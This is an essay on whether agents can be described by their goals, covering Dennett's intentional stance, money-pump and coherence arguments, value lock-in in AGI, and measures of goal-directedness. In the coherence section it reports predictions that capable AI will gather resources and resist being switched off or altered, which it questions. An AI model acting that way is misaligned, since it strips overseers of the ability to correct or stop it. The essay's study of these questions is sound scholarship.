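# Whether agents can be described by their goals, and what follows for value lock-in in advanced AI

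## What it means to say that an agent has a goal, and what value lock-in is

Goal attribution means describing a system as pursuing a goal, an outcome its actions aim at, to explain or predict what it does. People routinely do this with one another, and also with pets, companies, chess programs and chatbots. Value lock-in is an event that greatly narrows, for a very long time, the range of values that powerful actors might hold. Some researchers expect value lock-in to become technically possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning artificial intelligence (AI) that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, because a machine might keep its goals for far longer than any dynasty or church has. Whether a machine could do that depends partly on what it means for a machine to have a goal.

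### A thermostat, a chess program and a person

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the boiler on when the room gets colder than that and off when it gets warmer. One can say that it wants the room at 20 degrees. But anyone who has seen how the metal strip inside bends with the heat and breaks a circuit can already predict everything the thermostat will do, so the word "wants" only makes the description shorter.

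No human could work out a chess program's next move from the voltages in its billions of transistors. But someone who knows the rules of chess and assumes that the program wants to win can predict that it will probably not leave its queen where a pawn can take it for nothing. Similarly, nobody has ever had a full physical description of a person, but if we know that a woman wants to catch the 8:15 train, we can predict that she will set an early alarm and run along the platform.

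The modern debate began with machines similar to the thermostat. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at some final condition. A torpedo that uses signals from its target to correct its course meets this test, but a clock does not. They conceded that "may be interpreted" was vague, and philosophers have argued about the phrase ever since. The paper grew out of wartime work on predicting the paths of enemy aircraft and, according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, became central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of self-correcting systems.

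In *True Believers* (1981), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett offered the best-known way of making them less vague. He described three strategies for predicting what a thing will do, which he called stances. Someone taking the physical stance uses the thing's material and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. Someone taking the design stance ignores the material and assumes that the thing will behave as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but this method fails if the clock is pumped full of liquid helium.

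The intentional stance is a strategy for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with goals. One works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, then predicts that it will act to further those wants in light of those beliefs. The predictions are often coarse. In a typical chess position, dozens of moves are legal and perhaps half a dozen are worth considering, so the stance narrows the options without always identifying the move. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably in this way, even if coarsely, across a wide range of cases really does have beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing further to find out about whether it has them.

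Dennett's rule looks far too generous. He raised the objection himself, using the lectern he was speaking from as an example. If we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will not move. He answered that this "desire" gives us no new prediction, because we already knew the lectern would stand still and picked the desire to match. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, wanted a stricter rule, under which we can attribute a goal only when it unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. An animal may dig in one place, climb in another and sit motionless by a hole in a third. "It is looking for food" explains all three, and no single mechanism does. A single mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, so a thermostat does not qualify. Bennett's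 rule seems better for anyone who wants goal attributions to be informative, since under Dennett's many devices count as having goals even though the word "goal" tells an engineer nothing new about them.

### Is the goal inside the system?

Describing a system by its goals can predict its behaviour without showing why the prediction works. Realists about goals hold that a goal is a state inside the system, much as a person with influenza has a virus inside them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended a strong version, on which beliefs and desires are formulas in a "language of thought" physically present in the brain. An orderly internal process would then produce the orderly behaviour we observe, though slips and errors would make the behaviour less regular. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defends a weaker realism that does not depend on inner sentences. List argues that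 if treating a system as an agent explains it well, that is evidence that it is an agent, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but is not the ability itself. List differs from Dennett in allowing that this evidence could mislead.

The opposite camp treats talk of goals as only a convenient summary. On Dennett's reading, Richard Rorty held that the pattern exists only in the minds of observers, who agree with one another and mistake their agreement for success. Paul Churchland granted that talking this way helps us predict behavior well, but he expected neuroscience to find something so much better that scientists would stop referring to beliefs and desires altogether.

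Dennett's own position lies between these, and he set it out most carefully in *Real Patterns* (1991). The argument starts from a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, but some dots have been flipped at random. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending "ten black, ten white, repeat, except for dots 57, 88 …" takes fewer, as long as there are few exceptions. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anybody has found that description. As more dots are flipped, the list of exceptions grows until the description is no shorter than the dot-by-dot list, and there is no pattern left.

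Dennett then moved to the Game of Life, John Horton Conway's grid of cells that switch on and off by one rule. A cell with exactly three live neighbours is on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. The rule makes no mention of goals, and every cell is in plain view. Yet in principle one could build a computer out of these cells and have it play chess. Anyone who wanted to predict the cells could apply the rule to a few trillion of them through a few hundred thousand steps, or could work out White's best move. The second method sometimes fails, because the program may play badly or a stray cell may wreck the machine, but it saves an enormous amount of work. For Dennett, to say that the program's goal is real is to say that it makes this saving possible. This also answers Rorty, because it distinguishes the goal from the patterns astrologers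 see, which nobody has got rich by betting on.

Dennett accepted an awkward consequence of this position. Two observers, Brown and Jones, may have different accounts of what a woman named Ella believes and wants. Both accounts predict her behavior well, but they make different errors, sometimes about matters of life and death, and each observer treats the errors as noise. There may then be no deeper fact about which account gives Ella's real desires.

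In *True Believers*, Dennett had called this worry negligible in practice for human beings, and the thermostat shows why. The same device would regulate the water level if it were connected to a float in a water tank, or speed if it were connected to a train. Its "goal" depends on what it is connected to, because so little ties it to room temperature in particular. If it could also see occupants shivering, buy its own fuel and check the draught-proofing, each addition would leave fewer other jobs it could do unaltered and fewer rival interpretations of its goal. A person has so many connections to the world that only one interpretation, or a family of very similar ones, fits.

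It is much less clear that this holds for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. They are complicated enough, but Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that their desires are harder to guess than an animal's. Anyone who can see an animal's actions and guess its desires can infer its beliefs, and the desires are easy to guess because feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. With a language model, one has to guess desires and beliefs together, and the model readily takes up whatever role its instructions describe. Reducing training loss, the error score that training pushes down, is an obvious candidate for a desire, but the researchers compare it to genetic fitness, which shaped the animal but isn't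 something the animal thinks about.

List considers a related objection, that a model which gives different answers to different users has no stable inner states. He replies that such states might arise as a by-product of learning to predict text, because an accurate representation of the world helps with prediction. He cites work that found representations of place and time inside language models that stayed stable when the wording changed. This bears on whether models have beliefs, but does little to settle whether they have desires.

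In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers avoids part of the dispute by using the term "quasi-desires", which a model can have without having a genuine mind. Quasi-desires may be enough for value lock-in, since a machine in power whose quasi-values never changed would fix the future as firmly as one with values in the full sense.

### Policies, utility functions and two kinds of goal

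A policy is the rule, possibly involving chance, by which a system picks an action in each situation. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For a chess program, it might give 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. In the standard theory, an agent facing uncertain outcomes considers each action, multiplies the number for each possible outcome by its probability, and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. A move that gives the chess program a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of losing scores 0.6, so the program prefers it to a certain draw, which scores 0.5.

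We can, at least in principle, observe an agent's policy. We usually have to infer its utility function from that policy, and more than one function usually fits. A thermostat's policy fits a function that scores the room's temperature, but it fits one that scores the bend in the metal strip equally well, because in an ordinary house the two change together. To tell the functions apart, we would have to change one quantity without the other, for example by holding a match to the strip. A function that gives every outcome the same number fits any policy, so it is as uninformative as saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is.

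A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. Keeping the queen is an instrumental goal for a chess program, which will sacrifice the queen if doing so wins the game. Instrumental goals can change with circumstances even when terminal goals stay the same, so the worry about lock-in is mainly about terminal goals.

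### Value lock-in

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, says that global value lock-in happens at a certain time if, before it, powerful actors might end up adopting any of many different values and, after it, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller subset and are very unlikely ever to adopt any from outside. Permanent lock-in lasts until the civilisation ends. The paper also counts lock-in that ends sooner, as long as it lasts for millions of years and makes a substantial difference to how valuable the future is. Like Dennett's test for goals, the definition relies on prediction. "Very unlikely" means unlikely in the eyes of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations run their course but still cannot foresee such things as the weather.

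The philosopher Toby Ord defined lock-in differently in his book *The Precipice* (2020), as the point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman object that this definition needs to specify for whom change is impossible. Suppose that an AI government has full power to rewrite its constitution tomorrow, but its builders made it averse to ever doing so. Whether change is "almost impossible" depends on whether the government counts among those who could make it, which Ord's definition does not specify. Under the definition by probability, the values are clearly locked in.

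An acknowledged drawback of the newer definition is that it covers both a rash decision to freeze somebody's current best guess and a society that is still willing to change its mind but has reflected for so long that it probably never will. The term also doesn't imply that the result is bad. People might well want basic human rights to be locked in.

### Where the two subjects meet

Talk of locking in an AI's values seems to assume that the AI has definite values to lock in, which Forethought's paper does not take for granted. It says AGI systems might have goals cleanly separated from the rest of their thinking, for instance as an explicit utility function, so that learning new facts would not change them. But humans, the paper's only example of general intelligence, seem to store their values as a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. If AGI is like that, new experience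 could shift its values from time to time, an unplanned change known as value drift.

If an AI has no definite goal, lock-in through its goals might be impossible, because there would be nothing to hold constant. Lock-in might still happen in other ways. Engineers can copy software exactly without knowing what goal it has, if any, and a government could keep consulting the same frozen copy for centuries. Human values might also narrow without any person or machine aiming for that. The definition by probability covers these cases too, because it concerns which values powerful actors will hold, regardless of how they came to hold them.

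One can put four questions to any system, whether it is a human trader, a language model or an institution run by AGI:

1. Does naming a goal predict its behaviour better than a rival description does? The rival may be a mechanism, a habit or the imitation of human text.
2. Does one goal fit better than all others? Two goals that fit equally well so far may come apart in a new situation, as temperature and the metal strip do when someone strikes a match.
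3. Does the system hold the goal separately from the rest of what it knows? A good prediction cannot settle this, because the chess player in the Game of Life would be just as predictable either way.
4. Does the goal last? A separate store would help, but it may not be necessary: people have kept a faith or a grudge for a lifetime without, as far as anyone knows, having one.

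## A trader who can be exploited: whether a rational agent must have a utility function

Some researchers have argued that we can know, before anyone builds it, that any sufficiently capable machine will behave as though it had a utility function. Their reason is that a machine that didn't would lose money to anyone who understood how it makes choices. The argument starts with a very simple trader.

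### The money pump

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives the example of a woman who takes sugar in her coffee. She cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and when she cannot taste a difference she prefers less sugar. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and in that case she prefers the sweeter coffee. So she prefers one lump (A) to two (B), two to three (C), and three to one. Each of these preferences seems reasonable on its own.

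Suppose she starts with 10 dollars and the cup with one lump, and will pay a dollar to act on any of these preferences. She pays a dollar to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. She now has the cup she started with and 7 dollars. Philosophers call this a money pump, since the seller can repeat the trades. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats a version from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco and San Jose to Oakland keeps paying for taxis from one city to the next.

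The trader can avoid being exploited if she knows that there will be three offers and that refusing one ends the trading. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave her with one lump and 7 dollars. She prefers the three lumps and 9 dollars she would have if she refused it. She therefore accepts the first offer and refuses the second, having paid a dollar for a cup she likes better.

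Gustafsson answers with a sequence of offers that exploits traders who look ahead. The seller first offers to go away for a dollar. If the trader refuses, the seller will offer her the two-lump cup for free, and if she refuses that, the three-lump cup for free. If she refuses everything, she keeps her one lump. At the last offer, she would choose three lumps over one. Knowing this, she would treat the second offer as a choice between two lumps and three, and choose two. The first offer is then a choice between paying a dollar to keep one lump and getting two lumps for free, and she prefers one lump even at that price. She therefore pays a dollar to keep a cup she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson extends the sequence until she pays more than a million dollars.

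### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

A person can avoid circular preferences and still have no utility function. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what other conditions a person's preferences must meet for one to exist. Their conditions concern lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome.

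- Completeness: for any two lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X. If both hold, it is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.
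- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, then it also prefers a gamble that yields X with probability p and otherwise Z to one that yields Y with probability p and otherwise Z, whatever Z is and for any p between 0 and 1.

The theorem states that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some function u gives each outcome a number such that the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when

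Σ p(o in X) · u(o) ≥ Σ p(o in Y) · u(o),

where each sum runs over the possible outcomes o. Each side is an expected utility, the average of the numbers weighted by their probabilities. Preferences that meet the conditions are coherent preferences.

We can find these numbers by asking the agent about gambles. The best outcome gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Any other outcome gets the probability at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise. The chess program that gives a draw ½, for example, is indifferent between a certain draw and an even chance of winning or losing. The choice of 1 and 0 is arbitrary, like the choice of fixed points on a thermometer.

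The theorem shows what follows if preferences meet the conditions. It doesn't require the agent to do any of this arithmetic, and it involves no seller or lost money. We need some further reason to think that a machine's preferences will meet the conditions.

### From avoiding losses to having a utility function

Omohundro argued in 2007 and 2008 that a system that no utility function fits has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources for no benefit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, developed the idea in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that an agent that does not act as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some available alternative in a way the agent cares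 about and better in no way. The second is that sufficiently advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies. The conclusion is that such AI will look like an expected-utility maximiser.

People who accept this usually then predict that such a machine will gather resources and resist being switched off or altered. These are strong predictions about a machine nobody has built, and they rest on little more than the premise that it does not waste money.

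Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, rejects the second premise in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), but he also gives the best case for it. On that case, developers will put enormous work into making AGI competent, they and the market will drop weaker systems, and AI will help to improve its successors. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, these pressures should eliminate exploitability.

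### Any behaviour maximises something

In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that we learn nothing from the claim that "it will look like a utility maximiser", even if it is true. For any system, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to the complete history of what the system did and 0 to every other history. The system has then maximised that function. Coherence is therefore consistent with any behaviour, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out. A robot with a random number generator wired to its motors maximises a utility function in this sense, but it does not follow that the robot will try to take over the world.

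The woman with the coffee also maximises a utility function. Bales shows how with a trader who swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. If the trader values having a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, these preferences are not circular, because "an apple now" and "an apple later" are different outcomes. AI Impacts points out that airline passengers, too, routinely pay to end up where they began, because they want the trip.

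A natural reply is to allow only utility functions that depend on how things turn out, and not on the route. The woman ends with the same cup and 3 dollars less, so if she wants more money rather than less, no function of her final cup and cash fits her trades. The theory then rules out some behavior again, but only because we know that she cares about money. Without that knowledge, a function that gives every outcome the same number still fits her trades, and it fits the random robot's behavior as well. The restriction also excludes too much. It excludes a judge who cares whether the trial was fair as well as who went to prison, and it excludes the airline passenger, unless her memories of the trip count as part of how things turned out. If memories count, the woman's trades may fit a utility function after all, because she may have enjoyed the trading.

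Allowing only simple functions deals better with the random robot. A function that singles out one random history has to list every twitch, so it is no shorter than the record itself and, by Dennett's standard, captures no pattern. However, a short function can also fit something that has no goal in any interesting sense, as "stay put" perfectly fits Dennett's lectern. So a simple function must also predict better than a plain mechanical description does. Researchers have since tried to measure roughly this, in subjects including a mouse and a language model.

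The bigger problem for both replies is that neither restriction follows from the theorem. Each is a further claim about the system and needs its own argument. There is a decent argument for the restriction to outcomes. If developers score a system by its results, strategies that run in circles score badly and training removes them, so the system comes to act as though results matter. That seems plausible for systems trained on long tasks, but the evidence for it comes from how people train AI, and money pumps add little to that evidence.

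Shah's critics mostly accept his logic. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls the argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Katja Grace, in her AI Impacts essay *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), argues that there is still a pressure towards goals, even if there is no proof. Bales thinks the coherence argument could be rescued by finding out what sort of utility functions AGI is likely to have, perhaps by studying present-day systems or by assuming that simple functions take less computation. But Bales notes that this would weaken the argument's appeal, which was that it could predict the machine's behavior without requiring much knowledge of the machine.

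### The writer and the lawyer

Shah's objection doesn't challenge any of the four conditions, but another objection challenges the first, completeness. Completeness requires that an agent faced with two options either prefer one of them or be indifferent. It seems the easiest of the four conditions to accept, because the agent has to pick something.

Thornley distinguishes indifference from what he calls a preferential gap. Someone choosing between two pots of ten dollar bills is indifferent, and adding a dollar to either pot would make them prefer it. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg would not make them prefer the egg. An agent with a preferential gap has incomplete preferences.

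In *Agency is not a natural kind* (2026), the existential-risk researcher SJ Beard adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Beard would rather be a good writer than a bad one, and a good lawyer than a bad one, but has no preference between being a good writer and being a good lawyer. Suppose Beard also has no preference between being a slightly worse writer and being a good lawyer. Then no utility function can represent these preferences. If the good writer's life gets 10, the good lawyer's must also get 10, because Beard prefers neither. The slightly worse writer's life must get 10 for the same reason. But Beard prefers the good writer's life to the slightly worse writer's, so it needs a higher number.

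An agent like this can end up with something worse than it started with. It begins as a good writer and swaps to being a good lawyer, since it has no reason to refuse. For the same reason, it then swaps to being a slightly worse writer than it was at first.

Beard's solution is to refuse every trade that is not strictly better than the career one already has. The good writer turns down law, and the trading stops with the two careers still unranked. This works, but it makes the starting point matter a lot, since whoever begins as a writer stays one. Thornley's looser rule is never to choose anything worse than an option one previously turned down. The good writer may go into law but may not then become a slightly worse writer, because they have already turned down being a good one. Thornley shows that the rule blocks every money pump for completeness. He also shows that it never makes the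 agent act against its own preferences, provided the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which offers are coming and can reason backwards.

An agent with such a rule has a utility function only in Shah's empty sense. The threat of exploitation doesn't force the agent to put writing and law on a single scale, so it doesn't support the usual predictions.

### Replies to Thornley

Gustafsson gives a money pump specifically for incomplete preferences. In the example of the two careers, a good writer gets four offers in turn and keeps the present job by refusing them all. The first is to pay 1,000 dollars to receive no further offers, and the second is to pay 2,000 dollars for the same result. The third is a good lawyer's job, and the fourth is a slightly worse lawyer's job.

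At the fourth offer, the writer might take the worse lawyer's job, having no preference between that and writing. A cautious writer would avoid that risk by taking the good lawyer's job at the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between writing at a cost of 2,000 dollars and being a good lawyer, and again the writer might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore end in paying 2,000 dollars, and could not end in anything the writer prefers to paying 1,000, so a cautious writer accepts it and pays 1,000 dollars for a job that was free.

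Thornley's rule also protects against this sequence. A writer who has refused to pay 1,000 will never pay 2,000, and one who has refused the good lawyer's job will never take the worse one, so it is safe to refuse the first offer. But the rule makes choices depend on offers already refused. Gustafsson assumes that those offers should be ignored and that only the options still open should guide a choice.

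I think Gustafsson and Thornley are partly answering different questions. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires of anyone in any possible situation, and says it is irrelevant whether a money pump is ever likely to occur. Thornley asks what advanced machines will do. Even if it is irrational to take past choices into account, a machine with a memory could do so, and would then avoid losing money to the pump.

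Shah objected to Thornley's title and, in the discussion below the post, stated a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for switching between any two states of the world, and nobody can profit by trading it around a cycle of states. Then if it would pay to go from the first state to the second, and from the second to the third, it must demand payment to go from the third back to the first. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but it rules out only cyclic preferences, and it assumes completeness by giving the agent a price for every switch. The complete class theorem, the best-known result that does connect dominated strategies with expected utility, also assumes completeness, along with transitivity. By the end, the two agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake or merely left out an assumption. A follow-up post, *Let's look for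 coherence theorems*, makes the disputed claim precise and proves that it is false in general.

Bales is less convinced. He suspects that the money pump argument for completeness succeeds if "preference" just means how a system is disposed to choose, and that this sense of the word is enough for predicting the system. He does not argue the point at length.

### Would a capable machine bother?

Bales separately doubts whether AGI would avoid exploitation, partly because of how successful institutions behave. Suppose a company's board has three members. Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y. By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The board can therefore be money-pumped, even though each member's preferences are consistent. Yet companies in fierce competition let their boards vote. Democracies do something similar over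 time when one government prefers X to Y, the next prefers Y to Z, and the one after that prefers Z to X.

Bales concludes that an agent can't lose much by being exploitable in this narrow sense. It loses nothing if nobody is in a position to exploit it. Most real exploitation works by fraud, threats or better information, and consistent preferences don't protect against any of these. Effort spent making a machine's preferences consistent might be better spent teaching it about the stock market. Acting as a perfect expected-utility maximiser across a detailed model of the world may also take more computation than any machine could have.

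He also notes that nobody has found a money pump for the continuity condition. The nearest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some outcome, and also a penny to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk, or any smaller risk. That may be odd, but the agent reduces its risk each time it pays, so it suffers no guaranteed loss.

The comparison with boards has a weakness, which Bales partly acknowledges. Few people can put a long series of carefully ordered offers to a company's board, but an AI might face AI opponents that have its source code and could search for circular preferences far more thoroughly than any rival firm. Consistency would then be more valuable, most of all in situations the AI meets often. This is close to Bales's own conclusion that AGI will probably be pushed some way towards acting as an expected-utility maximiser, especially where exploitation is a real risk,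 but that we don't know how far.

### A useful lens or a natural kind

Beard uses the writer and the lawyer in a wider argument about agency. A natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is divided up, regardless of our interests. Gold is the standard example. Beard thinks agency is closer to weeds, the standard counterexample. Agency is one of the most useful ideas for predicting behaviour, but it summarises a jumble of impulses, habits and rules of thumb. If we forget this, we start to treat utility maximisers as the real agents, and people and language models as imperfect versions that will improve towards them. It then seems obvious that advanced AI will be a utility maximiser, although nobody has shown this.

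Several commenters replied that this attacks the wrong target. People talked about goals long before anyone wrote down the four conditions, and someone can explain what an agent is without mentioning utility. On this view, the conditions belong to the theory of rationality. An AI built to run a business could pursue profit relentlessly and dangerously while violating completeness. Beard accepted that the focus on the theorem might be misplaced, but thought that people often add a hidden assumption that agents will inevitably try to become rational.

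The commenters seem right about this. Having a utility function is neither sufficient for having a goal, as the triviality objection shows, nor necessary, as the company AI shows. So attributing goals to systems can still be useful even though the exploitation argument fails, but we have to examine each system to determine whether it has a goal.

It may not matter much whether agency is a natural kind. *We are confused about agency*, an essay on the mathematical study of agents, compares agency to biological life, whose many forms use different mechanisms but share principles. Biologists can study life well without drawing a sharp boundary around it, and Dennett's real patterns also lack sharp boundaries.

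Beard does identify one way in which the choice of description has consequences. By Beard's account, the physicist Leo Szilard told workers on the Manhattan Project to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them. This made the workers careful but did not change the uranium. Unlike uranium, language models learn from what people write, including what people write about AI, so describing them as single-minded maximisers might help to make them so, though this is speculative.

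### Does avoiding exploitation fix an agent's values?

The pressure to avoid losses penalises only certain patterns of trade, and many different sets of values avoid those patterns. A machine that wants as many forests as possible is as hard to exploit as one that wants as many car parks as possible. So is Beard's writer, who has no complete ranking of outcomes. Lock-in would look easier if the pressure drove every capable machine to a single complete ranking.

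A machine may also have little reason to remove a circle from its preferences. Bales imagines an AGI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and that is designing its successor. To remove the circle, it must drop one of the three preferences. Suppose it builds a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will then spend resources to get A instead of C, which is a worse outcome by the original's preferences, so the original might reasonably leave the circle in.

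An agent can lose money by changing its mind. If it holds B, pays a dollar on Monday to swap it for A, then comes to prefer B and pays a dollar on Tuesday to swap back, it ends up with B again and is two dollars poorer. An agent that could foresee such reversals would have a reason to prevent them. But the reason is only as strong as the losses are large, and democracies have long tolerated losses of this kind. The reason is also much weaker against slow drift in one direction than against swinging back and forth, because slow drift gives a trader few chances to sell the agent the same thing twice.

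Beard's trading rule might make values more persistent than a utility function would. An agent that gives up what it has only for something strictly better will permanently keep whichever of two incomparable options it started with. An institution that applied the same rule to its founding values could keep them indefinitely without ever judging them better than the alternatives.

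## A mouse and a language model in a maze: measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

We can't use money pumps to determine which machines have goals, so we have to examine machines one at a time. Dennett's test was whether attributing a goal to a system helps to predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this test into a number, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, which measures how much better we can predict the system by assuming that it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. The paper explains the measure with an imaginary mouse.

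### Scoring a mouse

The mouse stands in the middle of a row of squares. The cheese is at the left or right end with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which. It makes one move. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time.

MacDermott and colleagues first write the supposed goal as a utility function, say +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. They don't want to assume that only perfect agents have goals, so they consider every success rate, from always missing the cheese to always getting it. For each rate, they take the most random (highest-entropy) policy that achieves it. For example, if the cheese is on the left half the time and on the right half the time, a mouse could succeed 80% of the time by always going to cheese on the left and going to cheese on the right only 60% of the time. But wanting cheese doesn't explain why the mouse would do better on the left.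 The most random policy with the same success rate goes to the cheese 80% of the time on either side.

We then check how well each of these policies predicts the real mouse. A prediction's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did, so a confident and correct prediction scores 0 and anything worse scores below 0. The best predictor of this mouse is the policy that goes to the cheese 80% of the time. Its average score is

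0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

Someone who guesses at random gives each direction a probability of ½ and scores ln ½ ≈ −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always goes left has a goal-directedness of 0 because, although its moves are perfectly predictable, knowing where the cheese is does not help us predict them.

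For a system that makes several decisions, the formula is

MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ_D ( ln π*(D | s_D) − ln(1/n_D) ) ].

π is the system's actual policy, U is the utility function, and π* ranges over the policies that are as random as possible for each level of success at U. The sum runs over the decisions D, where s_D is what the system observes before each decision and n_D is the number of options it has. E_π is the average over what the system does.

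The result is closely related to Dennett's idea of a real pattern. Recording 100 of the mouse's moves one by one takes 100 bits. Someone who knows where the cheese was each time, and expects the mouse to go there 80% of the time, needs only about 72 bits on average.

MacDermott and colleagues proved three properties of the score. It stays the same if we scale or shift the utility function, for example by multiplying every outcome's utility by 10 or adding 5 to it. It is 0 for a system that acts completely at random, and reaches its maximum for one that always takes the uniquely best action. It is also 0 for any goal the system cannot affect, so a mouse would score 0 for the goal of good weather.

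The first of these has an odd consequence, because we may also multiply the utility function by −1. This turns the goal of getting the cheese into the goal of avoiding it, but doesn't change the score. A mouse that always avoids the cheese therefore scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, the same as a mouse that always finds it. The researchers note this and suggest that anyone who dislikes it could make the score negative for any system that does worse than chance. Without that change, a high score means only that the cheese is strongly related to where the mouse goes.

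Often we don't know which goal to test, but we can test a whole class of utility functions and keep the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues did this in a simulated world of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent has to get from one top corner to the other while the wind pushes it towards a cliff in between. As they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the score for the agent's real goal fell, because more policies would reach one of four squares by chance. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so the goal of reaching those squares predicted its moves better than the goal of reaching any of the four, even though it was maximising the latter. The goal that best predicts a system's behaviour can therefore be narrower than the one the system is pursuing.

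The score also has trouble separating instrumental goals from terminal ones. If a mouse can fill its stomach only by reaching the cheese, one of the paper's theorems implies that the mouse will score at least as high for reaching the cheese as for having a full stomach. This lets researchers find evidence of goals without waiting years for the final outcome, but it makes the score less useful for assessing lock-in, which requires knowing which goals would survive a change of circumstances.

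Any such score depends on what the utility function may refer to. If it may refer to the system's own actions, every policy without randomness gets the maximum score, which is Shah's triviality objection again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing utility functions that depend on results, such as whether the mouse has the cheese. For the same reason, they think scoring a language model on the text it writes would not be very informative.

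### A goal against a mechanism

Random guessing is a weak rival for a goal to beat. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had earlier used a stronger one. They calculated the probability that a system is an agent, which pursues a goal, as opposed to a device, which responds mechanically to its inputs. They started with even odds, worked out how probable the system's moves were under each description, and applied Bayes' rule:

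P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)].

The test subject was a triangle on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the agent description, the triangle could be heading for any of the balloons, with some rate of error. Under the device description, it chose each move based on its last move and what was in front of it. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, its moves were over 900 times as probable under the agent description. When it ran in circles, they were more than 200 million times as probable under the device description. When it followed the walls, the rule "turn right at a wall" predicted its moves far better than the goal of not bumping into them.

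In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. The device description predicted this path better when Orseau and colleagues allowed an agent only one fixed goal, but the agent description predicted it much better once they allowed occasional changes of goal. A system can therefore be much easier to predict as an agent than as a device even if it doesn't keep its goal for long.

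The test with two balloons also shows how much the answer depends on which descriptions the observer considers. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective. They count a thermostat as a borderline case because it is about as simple to describe as a device as it is to describe as an agent.

### Mice without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with variations on the mouse's maze. If we remove the cheese, every route is equally good for a cheese-seeker, so we cannot tell a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering about. If we replace the mouse with a stone, the stone can behave in only one way, so that behaviour is also its best. If we replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, a wandering mouse looks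 just like one seeking black holes.

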